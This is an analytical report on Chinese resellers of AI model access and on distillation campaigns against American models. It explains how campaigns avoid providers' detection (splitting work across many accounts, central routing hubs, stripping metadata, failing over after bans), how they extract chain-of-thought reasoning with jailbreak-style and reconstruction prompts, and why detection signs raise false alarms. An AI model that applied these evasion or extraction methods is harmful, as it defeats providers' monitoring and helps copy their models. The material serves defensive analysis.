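*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a scan for these servers by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security threats. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down the market by dropping the customers who run them.

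The number of businesses is surely much lower than 80,000, because one seller can run many servers. But the scan may have missed part of the market. All but 58 of the first 10,867 servers ran one of two free programs, while Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 resellers they identified used a different family of open-source software.

Qian describes a chain of specialists, few of whom run the whole business. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and others supply the phone numbers, payment cards and identities needed to register them. The transfer station buys from these suppliers and sells to developers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers, who repackage the access for individual customers on shopping sites. If Anthropic closes one station, its suppliers and customers remain available to the next one. Qian also reports that people in poorer countries are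 recruited to pass identity checks on a stranger's behalf. This is the most troubling part of the chain, but Qian's account of it relies on informal conversations and desk research, so it is hard to know how common this is.

The sellers are mostly small and hard to trace. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues studied. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Okta found two English-language services with fewer than 1,000 users each, and thinks Chinese-language sellers are more numerous and much larger.

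Transfer stations are not fully legal in China either. Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian writes that most stations skip these steps without punishment, but that the risk grows with the size of the business.

### Why it is so cheap

Qian gives the usual price as 1 RMB for usage officially priced at $1, a discount of about 86% at an exchange rate of 7 RMB to the dollar. The cheapest sellers charge a tenth of the official price or less. Okta found similar discounts of 70 to 90%.

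Chinese developers explain these prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals". The reseller profits from cheap accounts, from giving customers less than they paid for, and from selling records of their conversations.

Some resellers get cheap accounts by collecting the free credit that providers give new customers, buying other people's unused allowances, or misusing discounts for companies and students. Others divide one flat-rate subscription among many users. Some accounts were paid for with stolen cards and cost the reseller almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share of cheap accounts the stolen-card accounts make up.

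Free credit alone can explain a very low price. Okta describes a service that charges 5 to 15% of the official rate and openly attributes this to bonus credit on cloud accounts. In July 2026, Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 in credit. A reseller who sells that $100 of usage at a tenth of its price takes in $10, and makes a profit if the account cost less than that to obtain. Credits for start-ups are far larger, up to $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google, but applicants have to qualify.

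Resellers can also profit by delivering a cheaper model under an expensive model's name. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the German research centre CISPA, tested eight models at each of three resellers in late 2025. They put a fixed set of questions to each of the 24 combinations and compared the replies with the typical replies of many models. In 11 cases, or 46%, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. When the researchers tried the method on services whose real model they knew, it wrongly flagged a correctly labelled model 3% of the time and missed a swap 5% of the time.

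The 46% figure overstates how often customers got a worse model. In four of the 11 mismatches, the replies matched a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The reseller may have had spare access to the better model, or the test may have confused two closely related models. In the other seven, or 29% of the 24 cases, the customer seems to have received a weaker or older model.

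A model that passes an identity test can still perform worse through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three resellers but scored about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning allowance to save money. Qian cites this result as evidence of model swapping and describes the study as an audit of 17 services, but the researchers identified 17 services and tested three.

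None of those 24 combinations involved Claude, the model most in demand. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra at 20 resellers. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and cheaper models usually get wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers with low prices gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference that large would occur about 7% of the time if price were unrelated to the result. The worst reseller's "Opus 5" got 41% of the answers right, while the real one got all of them. Three of the low-priced resellers passed, however, so a low price alone does not prove that a reseller's model is fake.

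Both samples are small, and neither is random. Wu and colleagues also left out resellers without an English interface or card payment, which excludes much of the Chinese market. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations switched between passing and failing.

Some resellers also appear to bill for more tokens than customers use. Five of the 20 reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of the five, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. A reseller who charges 14% of the official price per token but counts four times as many tokens gives an actual discount of about 43%.

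A laboratory that buys training data through a transfer station may pay for Claude's answers but train its model on answers from a small domestic model. The substitution can also mislead anyone trying to reconstruct what a laboratory took, because the laboratory's internal records would list "Claude Opus" even where the reseller had sent another model's answers.

### Logs as training data

Ordinary customers' use of a transfer station can supply data for distillation. The station has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so its operator can keep the full text of every prompt and response. Records of coding work are especially valuable because they contain real problems, the model's successive attempts and often a sign of which attempt the programmer accepted. A model developer who buys these records can skip the first two steps of distillation, choosing prompts and collecting responses.

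There is little evidence that this trade exists on a large scale. Qian reports that several Chinese developers say reselling access attracts customers, while the real profit comes from the logs. But she says it is unverified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, and to whom. She did find datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but the source of the text was unclear. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, draws on Qian's investigation but treats the sale of logs to Chinese model makers as established.

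*AI Transfer Stations*, a June 2026 warning from China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, gives some support to the American accusations. It says that leaks of users' private data and resale of data occur "from time to time" at these services. The ministry has no obvious interest in supporting the accusations. However, it was warning Chinese users about their own data, and resale to fraudsters would worry it as much as resale to an AI laboratory.

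Low prices are poor evidence that a reseller is selling its customers' conversations. Qian argues that only the sale of logs can bring prices down to 10% or 5% of the official rate, but Okta's example of the cloud credits and the arithmetic of shared subscriptions both suggest that prices can fall that low without it. Customers can't tell from the answers they get either, because the answers look the same whether or not the operator keeps a copy.

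### Shared subscriptions

A subscriber, unlike an API customer, pays a flat monthly fee for use within limits. The agencies write that the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers.

A worked example shows why sharing pays. The 20-exchange coding task in the earlier cost estimate came to $1.25 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose that a team runs 40 such tasks a day on one subscription costing $200 a month, and that the plan's limits allow this:

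- Metered access: 40 tasks × 30 days × $1.25 = $1,500
- Subscription: $200, or 13% of the metered price

The subscription breaks even at 160 tasks a month, a little over five a day. A programmer who runs three a day would use only $112.50 worth of tokens and would do better to pay by the token. Five programmers who share a subscription and each run eight tasks a day get the whole $1,500 worth of tokens for $40 each. A provider can offer such a plan because most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused at night and on weekends, whereas a shared account is always in use.

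The saving shrinks if the metered customer gets a discount on text the model has already read, which makes up most of the input in agentic work. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal input price for this text, the task costs about $0.40 and the monthly bill is about $475, still more than twice the price of the subscription.

A reseller that sells $1,500 worth of usage at the going rate takes in 1,500 RMB, or $214, which just covers a $200 subscription. If it passed on the discount for repeated text, it would take in about $68 for the same work and lose money. Qian writes that stations that keep switching accounts often lose this discount, so their customers pay the full rate for repeated text that would otherwise be almost free. This apparent defect may be part of what makes the service profitable.

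StepFun is the agencies' example of the subscription tactic. SecureWorld reports that the company pooled employee accounts and load-balanced sessions, using software to spread the work so that no single account carried too much of it. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* describes teams of developers running many sessions at once on premium accounts. A laboratory collecting training data might use this arrangement, but so might a software company that wants to save money on subscriptions while its programmers use Claude for their work.

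Flat-rate plans also give a company a reason to do what the agencies call systematic quota and cost optimization, which means automatically choosing the cheapest route for each request. The company saves money by using up its prepaid allowance before sending requests that are billed individually. SecureWorld takes this optimization as a sign that the companies run distillation with the discipline of a production system, but a transfer station also has to keep its costs down to stay in business.

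MiniMax and Moonshot would save $870,000 by paying 13% of the estimated $1 million price of their exchanges, but access was probably the greater attraction. A single subscription looks like it belongs to one enthusiastic programmer, whereas a new API customer who spends hundreds of thousands of dollars attracts scrutiny.

### Who the customers are

Qian found that the public market for proxy access is much larger than American accounts suggest. Its customers include professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists, and most of them just want a better model than they can get legally, at a price they can afford. She objects that the American accounts get the market's purpose wrong. In her reading, both Anthropic's February post and the White House memorandum of April treat proxy networks as something a few laboratories designed to extract American models.

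Other evidence supports her. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model's API, of which 21 relied on at least one shadow API. They then traced those services through public code and counted 187 papers that had used one, mostly by authors in China and other places with restricted access. These users were academics running experiments, and they left the reseller's address in their published code, which suggests they had little to hide. Willison (2026), a software developer summarizing another investigation of the market, writes that buyers want cheap tokens, a way around regional limits and, "in some cases", data for distillation.

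Anthropic's own figures support this. Customers it found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts this at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest that Anthropic has described, took place in that period and involved 28.8 million exchanges. These would be worth $1.8 million at the rate of the coding example, or $18 million if every exchange were as long as Lambert's upper estimate and every token cost the output price. That is about 0.1% to 1% of the revenue from rule-breakers.

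The comparison is rough because the revenue comes from every country and every kind of violation, and usage paid for with free credit may bring in none. But the gap is so wide that distillers can hardly account for most of the forbidden use unless Anthropic has missed nearly all of them. Comparing the numbers of accounts gives a similar result. 袁 reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while the February and June accusations together involve about 49,000, or 0.4% as many. Many of the 11.4 million may have been spam or automated sign-ups with no connection to China.

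Team Cymru found that seventeen transfer stations that sent requests straight to Anthropic's API uploaded about 81 gigabytes over eight days and downloaded 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers could not read the requests, and say only that the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. The traffic looks like agentic coding, because coding agents send much more text than they receive (20 tokens for every one in the earlier example), while someone collecting long worked answers to short questions would download more than they upload. It could come from thousands of programmers at work or from a laboratory recording how Claude solves programming tasks.

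Qian's objection does not refute the agencies. They write that the accused companies use this gray market, not that they created it or are its main customers, and a laboratory can take a great deal of data while making up a tiny part of the trade. If operators do sell their logs, ordinary use also becomes harder to separate from distillation, since a student's homework session may end up in a training set without the student's knowledge. The objection does matter for remedies, because the market would survive even if all six companies stopped buying. Uren calls the distillation campaigns an offshoot of a market that many kinds of customer pay for, and expects American efforts to disrupt it to have limited effect.

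### Tracing traffic to a laboratory

When a request comes through a transfer station, the provider sees the station's account and network address, regardless of who sent the request. To connect it with a laboratory, the provider also needs a pattern in the prompts, a link between accounts, or information from the reseller, another company or an intelligence agency.

How hard it is to attribute requests to a laboratory depends on the route. StepFun's alleged pools are easier to trace because the accounts belonged to the company's own employees, and a few identified accounts could lead to the rest. A transfer station mixes requests from different customers in the same accounts. Suppose it has 1,000 accounts and spreads requests evenly, and a laboratory sends 10% of the traffic. Every account then carries some of the laboratory's requests. A provider that attributes all the traffic on those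 accounts to the laboratory will overstate the laboratory's use tenfold. If the provider counts only prompts that match a known pattern, it will miss the laboratory's more ordinary requests. The number of fraudulent accounts is even less informative, since it mainly reflects how the reseller runs its business.

A laboratory that bought logs would never send the provider a request, so the provider would see only programmers fixing bugs through a transfer station. A provider's records can therefore understate how much of its model's output a company trained on. They can also overstate it, because some of the people who use Claude through a reseller presumably work for one of the six companies but have nothing to do with training its models.

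Anthropic's ownership rule has probably made users harder to trace. When a Singapore subsidiary had a corporate account, Anthropic knew the customer's name. If the same firm now buys access through a transfer station, it pays less, Anthropic knows less about it, and the station's operator has a copy of every prompt the firm sends.

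## Spreading requests to avoid detection, and the signs that remain

Besides resellers, which hide who sent a request, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe methods that hide which requests belong together. A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A provider that receives only some of the variations, or doesn't notice that the accounts are connected, has little evidence of distillation.

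The agencies write that the six companies split their operations among providers, platforms and access routes to avoid "single-point detection", meaning detection by any one company from its own records.

### What one provider can no longer see

The simplest method is to divide requests among many accounts. Providers set rate limits, which cap how much an account can use in a given period, so 200 accounts have 200 times the limit of one. Dividing the requests also makes each account look ordinary. A campaign that sends 1,000,000 requests in 30 days would average more than 33,000 a day from one account, which a provider would easily notice, but only about 33 a day per account if it used 1,000 accounts. That is normal for one programmer and close to the average of 26 in Alibaba's alleged campaign. The provider still has a record of every request, but no single account's total is enough to reveal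 the campaign.

Using several platforms keeps some requests out of the model developer's records. If a laboratory uses Claude through a cloud platform, the cloud company may not share the prompts with Anthropic. Amazon has promised customers of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, that the models' developers can't see what they send. Anthropic is presumably best able to recognize distillation of Claude, but on such a platform only the cloud company can look for it.

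If the campaign also divides its million requests equally among Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, each developer receives only a quarter of them. The companies probably divided their requests by skill instead, since the agencies write that they tried to take the best capabilities of each model. OpenAI might then see only mathematics requests and Anthropic only coding requests, and neither would recognize an attempt to train a general-purpose model.

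Moonshot's campaign suggests that using different types of accounts can hide an operation as well as using a large number of them. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of fraudulent accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or roughly 3,400 to 34,000 exchanges per account. The average across the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns was about 690. Although Moonshot's accounts were unusually busy, Anthropic found them harder to recognize as one operation because they were of different types and used several access routes.

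A company needs software to manage so many accounts and models, and the agencies describe a central routing hub that does this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, reports that the hub routes each request according to availability and remaining quota. Only the hub's operator can see the whole campaign. Each provider sees a share that depends partly on other providers' prices, limits and outages, so it can't estimate the total from its own records. A sudden fall in traffic from a group of accounts may mean that the campaign has ended or that another route has become cheaper.

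Central routing also leaves traces, because accounts that get their work from one program tend to behave alike. The owners of unrelated accounts would start work, take breaks and hit their limits at different times. Anthropic noticed identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts. It interpreted these as load balancing, meant to get more requests through, keep the service reliable and avoid detection.

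Request metadata can link accounts even when their behaviour doesn't. SecureWorld reports that the companies' infrastructure removed it automatically, so developers didn't have to remember to do it. The provider can still read the prompt and see which account sent it, but may not learn which office, computer or person the request came from.

The cleaning can't have removed all the metadata, however. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Perhaps the companies started removing metadata only later, or sent some requests by routes that didn't remove it. Providers can name only the distillers who left evidence, so a campaign that removed its metadata successfully might appear in no public accusation, or only as unexplained traffic from a reseller.

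Removing metadata isn't incriminating in itself. A hospital or bank may strip names and addresses from requests to protect its staff and customers.

Failover, the automatic switch to another route when one is blocked, makes bans less effective. Ordinary software uses it to keep working during a supplier's outage. After a provider bans a group of accounts, the campaign may continue through accounts the provider hasn't linked to them or through a competitor's model, so the provider can't tell whether the distiller has given up or moved. The ban also shows the distiller which accounts the provider had identified. This helps explain why the agencies recommend altering the answers sent to some suspected distillers as well as blocking accounts.

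A failover can reveal a campaign if the same request is sent through a banned account and, moments later, through another account. A provider that receives both requests can match them, but if the second goes to a competitor, neither company can make the match alone.

### MiniMax's switch within 24 hours

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic, SecureWorld and CyberInsider attribute this switch to MiniMax, but Security Affairs attributes it to Moonshot.

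According to SecureWorld, the agencies take the speed of the switch as evidence that MiniMax was monitoring American providers and already had the infrastructure. Both are likely, but neither requires much effort. Providers announce new models publicly, and a company with central routing may need to change only one setting to use them. Many legitimate software firms also move to a new Claude model on the day it is released. The switch is good evidence that MiniMax could redirect its traffic centrally, but weak evidence of how large or well funded the operation was.

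Anthropic doesn't name the new model, and the agencies' list for MiniMax doesn't clearly identify it. If MiniMax was training M2, released on 27 October 2025, the new Claude model was probably Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, or Haiku 4.5, released on 15 October. The agencies list neither for MiniMax. They list an unspecified Claude Opus, which could be Opus 4.5, but Anthropic released that on 24 November, too late for M2. Either the list is missing a model or the switch helped a later MiniMax model that the agencies don't mention.

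A provider could look for accounts with different registered owners that all switch models within a few hours of each other, since a common controller might explain the timing. Such a switch would be more revealing on an ordinary day than on the day a model is released, when many unrelated customers also switch.

### What providers can look for

The agencies recommend watching for several signs that a provider can detect without knowing who is behind an account. The descriptions in the first column come from the advisory's summary and from coverage by CyberInsider, Security Affairs and SecureWorld. Most of the innocent explanations are common among an AI company's ordinary customers.

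| Sign | Why a campaign might show it | Legitimate customers who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | Many people or programs share a flat-rate plan | A programmer who runs several coding agents all day |
| A new account at maximum use immediately | A replacement account takes over existing work | A company that moves a finished product from another provider |
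| Activity around the clock | Software sends the requests | Firms with overnight jobs or staff in several time zones |
| One account on many network addresses | Several people or servers share it | Travelling employees, users of mobile networks, programs on cloud servers |
| Similar registration and payment details | One buyer opens many accounts | Departments of a company, or a university that pays for its students |
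| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | Training a skill takes many examples | A customer-service chatbot, a law firm reviewing contracts, a group testing models |

Usage out of proportion to the subscription is a hard sign for a provider to act on. In the earlier example, a shared $200 plan yielded $1,500 worth of use, or 7.5 times its price. A single customer could reach the same ratio within the plan's limits, so a provider that treats full use of the allowance as suspicious will suspect people for using what they paid for. CyberInsider describes the sign more narrowly, as traffic on the scale of a large business coming from a consumer subscription.

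Immediate maximum use is a better sign of distillation, at least for accounts that claim to belong to individuals. Security Affairs contrasts it with legitimate adoption, which normally grows gradually. Most people try a few questions before they give a model serious work, but an account that replaces a banned one may already have a long queue of requests. The campaign as a whole can still grow slowly. Security Affairs reports that StepFun increased its daily spending as its operation expanded.

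Security Affairs describes round-the-clock use as activity without the idle periods a human would have. This sign is much less useful now that programmers leave coding agents running overnight. It was never very useful for API customers, because the API exists so that software can send requests. It is most useful for a plan sold to one person, but even there it may show only that the person uses an automated tool.

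The agencies describe query volumes of thousands to millions on a single topic as "far exceeding legitimate use". That is plausible for millions of queries from an individual's account, but an airline's chatbot could easily answer thousands of questions about bookings in a day. Anthropic describes the distinguishing signs of a campaign more carefully: high volume in a few areas, very repetitive structure, and subjects especially valuable for training a model.

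Even repetitive structure has ordinary causes. A developer who builds an application on Claude usually writes one fixed set of instructions, and the software adds each customer's question to it, so thousands of requests begin with the same text. A normal application sends these requests from its own account, while a distillation campaign may send them from hundreds of accounts with no declared connection. But a popular free programming tool can also send the same instructions from thousands of unrelated accounts, because each user connects it to their own. A provider has to recognize such tools before it can use repetition as a sign of distillation.

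Most of the signs indicate that people are sharing or reselling an account, but don't show what they do with the answers. Twenty students who use Claude for homework through a transfer station could produce heavy use, activity at all hours, many network addresses and suspicious payment details without training a model. Anthropic might have good reason to ban the account, but it would be wrong to count the students' use as distillation. Only the prompts give any evidence of purpose, and that evidence is indirect because training takes place after the answers have left the provider's servers.

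Anthropic says it has built classifiers that separate likely distillation requests from ordinary use, and tools that look for coordination across large numbers of accounts. It has also tightened identity checks for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. The checks will make access harder for some honest students and small companies.

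### Why most flagged accounts could be innocent

eSecurity Planet warns that a detector needs behavioural context and has to combine evidence about identities, infrastructure and access routes. Arithmetic supports this advice, because even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when distillers are rare.

In a hypothetical case, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillation campaigns. A test flags 95% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

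- Campaign accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Innocent accounts flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of flagged accounts that belong to campaigns: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

About 9% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lock out more than ten innocent customers for each campaign account it caught, and would still miss 50 campaign accounts.

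The provider could apply a second test with the same error rates and act only on accounts flagged by both. If the tests are independent, the second flags 95% of the 950 campaign accounts already flagged, or about 903, and 1% of the 9,990 innocent ones, or about 100. About 90% of the accounts flagged by both tests then belong to campaigns, but the provider misses about 97 campaign accounts instead of 50.

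The same calculation is shorter using odds. Before any test, the odds that an account belongs to a campaign are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies the odds by 95, because a campaign account is 95 times as likely to test positive as an innocent one (95% versus 1%). After one positive result, the odds are 95 to 999, a probability of 8.7%. After a second, they are about 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

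The second multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that innocent accounts that fail the first test are no more likely than other innocent accounts to fail the second. The agencies' signs aren't independent. A small software company that runs coding agents all night will show activity around the clock, heavy use for its subscription and perhaps requests from several cloud servers, all because of those agents. Suppose that 30% of the innocent accounts that fail the first test also fail the second, instead of 1%, while the second test still catches the same share of campaign accounts.

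| Rule for flagging | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share that belong to campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Two positive tests, independent | About 903 | About 100 | 90% |
| Two positive tests, overlapping | About 903 | About 3,000 | 23% |

When two tests overlap, more than three-quarters of the accounts that fail both are innocent. Security Affairs says that any one sign might mean nothing, but that the agencies are counting on the combination being fairly reliable. Its reliability depends on which signs a provider combines. Volume, hours and speed of adoption all measure how intensively someone uses a model, so each adds little to the others. A shared payment card or an unusual prompt repeated across accounts is more likely to add new information.

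Overlap between tests can also cause them to miss the same campaign accounts. If a campaign keeps each account's use low, it may escape all three tests of intensity, and adding a fourth would not help to detect it.

Looking at whole groups of accounts can still lead to legitimate users being flagged. Suppose 20 accounts share a payment method and all run at their limits. If each independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 20 mistakes would seem very unlikely. But if the accounts belong to a company with 20 programmers who all use the same tools, they are closer to one observation than to 20, because whatever causes one to be wrongly flagged will probably affect the rest.

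A provider can identify guilty accounts much more reliably if it starts from a lead instead of searching all its accounts. Suppose it has found a reseller's network in which one account in ten carries distillation traffic. Of the accounts there flagged by a single positive result, about 91% would be guilty. That assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, which is optimistic because a reseller's ordinary customers share accounts and addresses too. Still, this is why Anthropic could be right to claim "high confidence" in its attributions, even though a general search using the same signs would mostly flag innocent people. Its investigators also used network addresses and metadata, and for MiniMax they compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans.

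### Sharing evidence between companies

Another company's records can provide more independent evidence than another test on the same account. Suppose each of four providers investigates any group of accounts that sends it more than 25,000 nearly identical prompts in a week. A campaign that sends 20,000 to each provider, or 80,000 in total, would trigger no investigation, but the providers could find it if they compared the patterns. The agencies' call for shared intelligence rests on this reasoning and, as CyberScoop notes, extends to the government.

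Some companies had begun sharing information before the advisory. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities technical indicators, which are traces that help others recognize the same actors. In some cases, partners who had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms corroborated Anthropic's attributions. This is the most concrete public result of sharing so far, but Anthropic doesn't name the partners or say which of the three campaigns they confirmed.

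The Frontier Model Forum offers a more permanent channel. In March 2025 its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the forum to share information about distillation. SecureWorld therefore slightly overstates the problem when it writes that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for this, but it is right that the advisory doesn't specify who should bring the companies together or what legal protection they would have. The forum's 2025 agreement covered the three largest American cloud companies, but not xAI or any independent aggregator.

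ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that the government has also promised to warn companies, and that the White House memorandum of April 2026 already described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios, the memorandum's author, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. This is possible, but a company that loses access keeps the data it has collected and the models it has trained.

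Other industries have permanent organizations for this work, called information sharing and analysis centers. One of them, WaterISAC, passed the advisory on to water utilities within two days. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a similar center for AI security under the Department of Homeland Security. A center could circulate warnings quickly, but to detect a divided campaign, its members would also have to compare records about particular customers, which is legally and commercially much harder.

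Antitrust law is one difficulty, because competitors who agree on which customers to refuse may be accused of a boycott. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats for security purposes. However, the act doesn't count an action as a threat if it only breaks a consumer's terms of service or licence, and distillation through an ordinary paid account could fall under that exception. False identities, stolen cards and attempts to evade a regional ban are easier to describe as security threats, but a company's lawyers might reasonably want a clearer answer before it hands over customer records. A permanent system would also be hard to base on the act, because Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and at first revived it for less than three months.

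The companies also have commercial reasons not to share information. A list of Anthropic's most active suspicious accounts would probably show some of its largest honest customers, how much they use and what for, and OpenAI and Google would like to sell to those customers. Cloud platforms and aggregators have a different conflict of interest, since they earn money from each request and don't suffer directly if someone uses the answers to train a rival to Claude. Transfer stations have no reason to join.

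Payment details, network addresses and prompts are the best evidence that accounts at different companies belong together, but they are also the private information that customers least expect a company to share. The 2015 act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat, but a provider often can't tell whether information is related until after comparing it with other companies' data. A cloud company that promised to keep prompts from model developers would have to break that promise or search the prompts itself.

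Providers can expose less customer data by converting each payment card number or email address into a code and comparing only the codes. This works when two records match exactly, but prompts in a distillation campaign vary, and changing a single word produces a different code. To match prompts, providers would need a looser comparison that reveals more of the text.

If Anthropic flags a customer and OpenAI then flags the same customer because Anthropic did, the two flags are only one piece of evidence. Treating them as independent repeats the error in the overlapping tests, with worse consequences, because an innocent company could lose access to Claude and GPT at the same time. Sharing only a list of suspects is faster, but mistakes are less likely if companies share the underlying traces, which each provider can check against its own records.

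Just Security argues that the industry's technical defences have proven insufficient, and a May 2026 Lawfare commentary expresses doubt that the government's plan will deter Chinese laboratories. Better information sharing among providers could still make direct campaigns more expensive, since a payment card or network address that one provider has identified would become useless at several others. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop but purchases of other people's conversations remain difficult to catch. Even if every provider pooled its records, those records would contain only the original customers' conversations.

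## Prompting models to reveal their reasoning

A distiller with an Anthropic or OpenAI account sees only the text that the company chooses to show, which for the strongest American models no longer includes the full chain of thought (CoT). The NSA, CISA and FBI name "CoT reasoning extraction" among the campaigns' advanced tactics. CyberInsider reports that the agencies describe attempts to extract hidden reasoning with jailbreak-style prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards.

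### Why providers hide the chain of thought

A reasoning model usually writes far more than its users see. It may produce many pages of working, with false starts, checks and changes of plan, before giving a one-page answer. OpenAI shows users a summary of this working. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, the full version is more useful as training material because it contains information missing from the final answer.

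OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the hidden text "protected reasoning" and gives two reasons to guard it. Extraction can expose information that the model left out of its answer, and it can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. The first reason matters most for dangerous questions, since a model may work through part of a harmful procedure before refusing. The second is partly commercial. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for not showing the model's reasoning.

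The Frontier Model Forum ranks distillation from chains of thought among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

### One problem, with and without the steps

Suppose a distiller asks a teacher for the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰. The answer is 1. The distiller might get any of the following texts to train on.

| Text | What the student sees after the question |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 |
| Summary | Found a repeating pattern in the last digits and used it to get 1. |
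| Full chain of thought | 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1. Next comes 16,807, which ends in 7, so the pattern seems to restart after four. 100 divided by 4 leaves no remainder, which points to the fourth digit, 1. Check with a smaller case: 7⁸ should also end in 1, and 2,401 × 2,401 does. |

Training on the answer alone makes the student more likely to write "1" after this question, but doesn't help it with 7¹⁰², which ends in 9. The student might infer the rule from thousands of answers for different powers, but perhaps only for powers of seven. The full chain of thought demonstrates a method that also works for 3⁵⁰ or 8³¹, and shows how to test a pattern on a smaller case before relying on it.

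The steps are also easier to learn than going straight from question to answer. Powers of seven end in one of four digits, so a student that guesses will be right 25% of the time. If it instead writes out four steps (list the last digits, notice the cycle, divide by four, read off the digit) and gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all four right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, that figure rises to 92%.

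A student model trained on the summary learns which method to use but has to work out how to apply it. That matters little here because the method is simple. It matters more in a long programming task, where the chain of thought may show why the model looked for the bug in one file rather than another, or why it abandoned its first fix. Today's models can already solve the 7¹⁰⁰ problem, so a distiller would want reasoning traces (stored chains of thought) from harder tasks.

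### Reconstructed reasoning

A distiller who can't see a teacher model's original reasoning can ask the model to write a new version. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had done this by prompting Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Anthropic considered this a way to produce chain-of-thought training data at scale. The American agencies accuse DeepSeek of extracting reasoning capabilities and list "writing using CoT drafts" among the things it distilled. Their account overlaps with Anthropic's in several places, and that phrase may refer to the same prompts.

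A reconstruction is new writing, which Claude can produce without revealing any hidden text, much as a teacher can write a model solution from an answer key. If asked why 7¹⁰⁰ ends in 1, Claude would probably explain that the last digits of powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four and that 100 is divisible by four. It might well leave out parts of its original reasoning, such as a check on 7⁸ or an earlier attempt to multiply everything out. It could even use a different method.

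A reconstruction is shorter and cheaper than the original reasoning, and a student model can learn the correct steps from it. But a student trained only on clean solutions gets little practice at noticing mistakes and recovering from them, which is much of what a reasoning model does on hard problems. If the finished answer was wrong, the teacher may also write a persuasive argument for it, so a distiller still has to check the answers.

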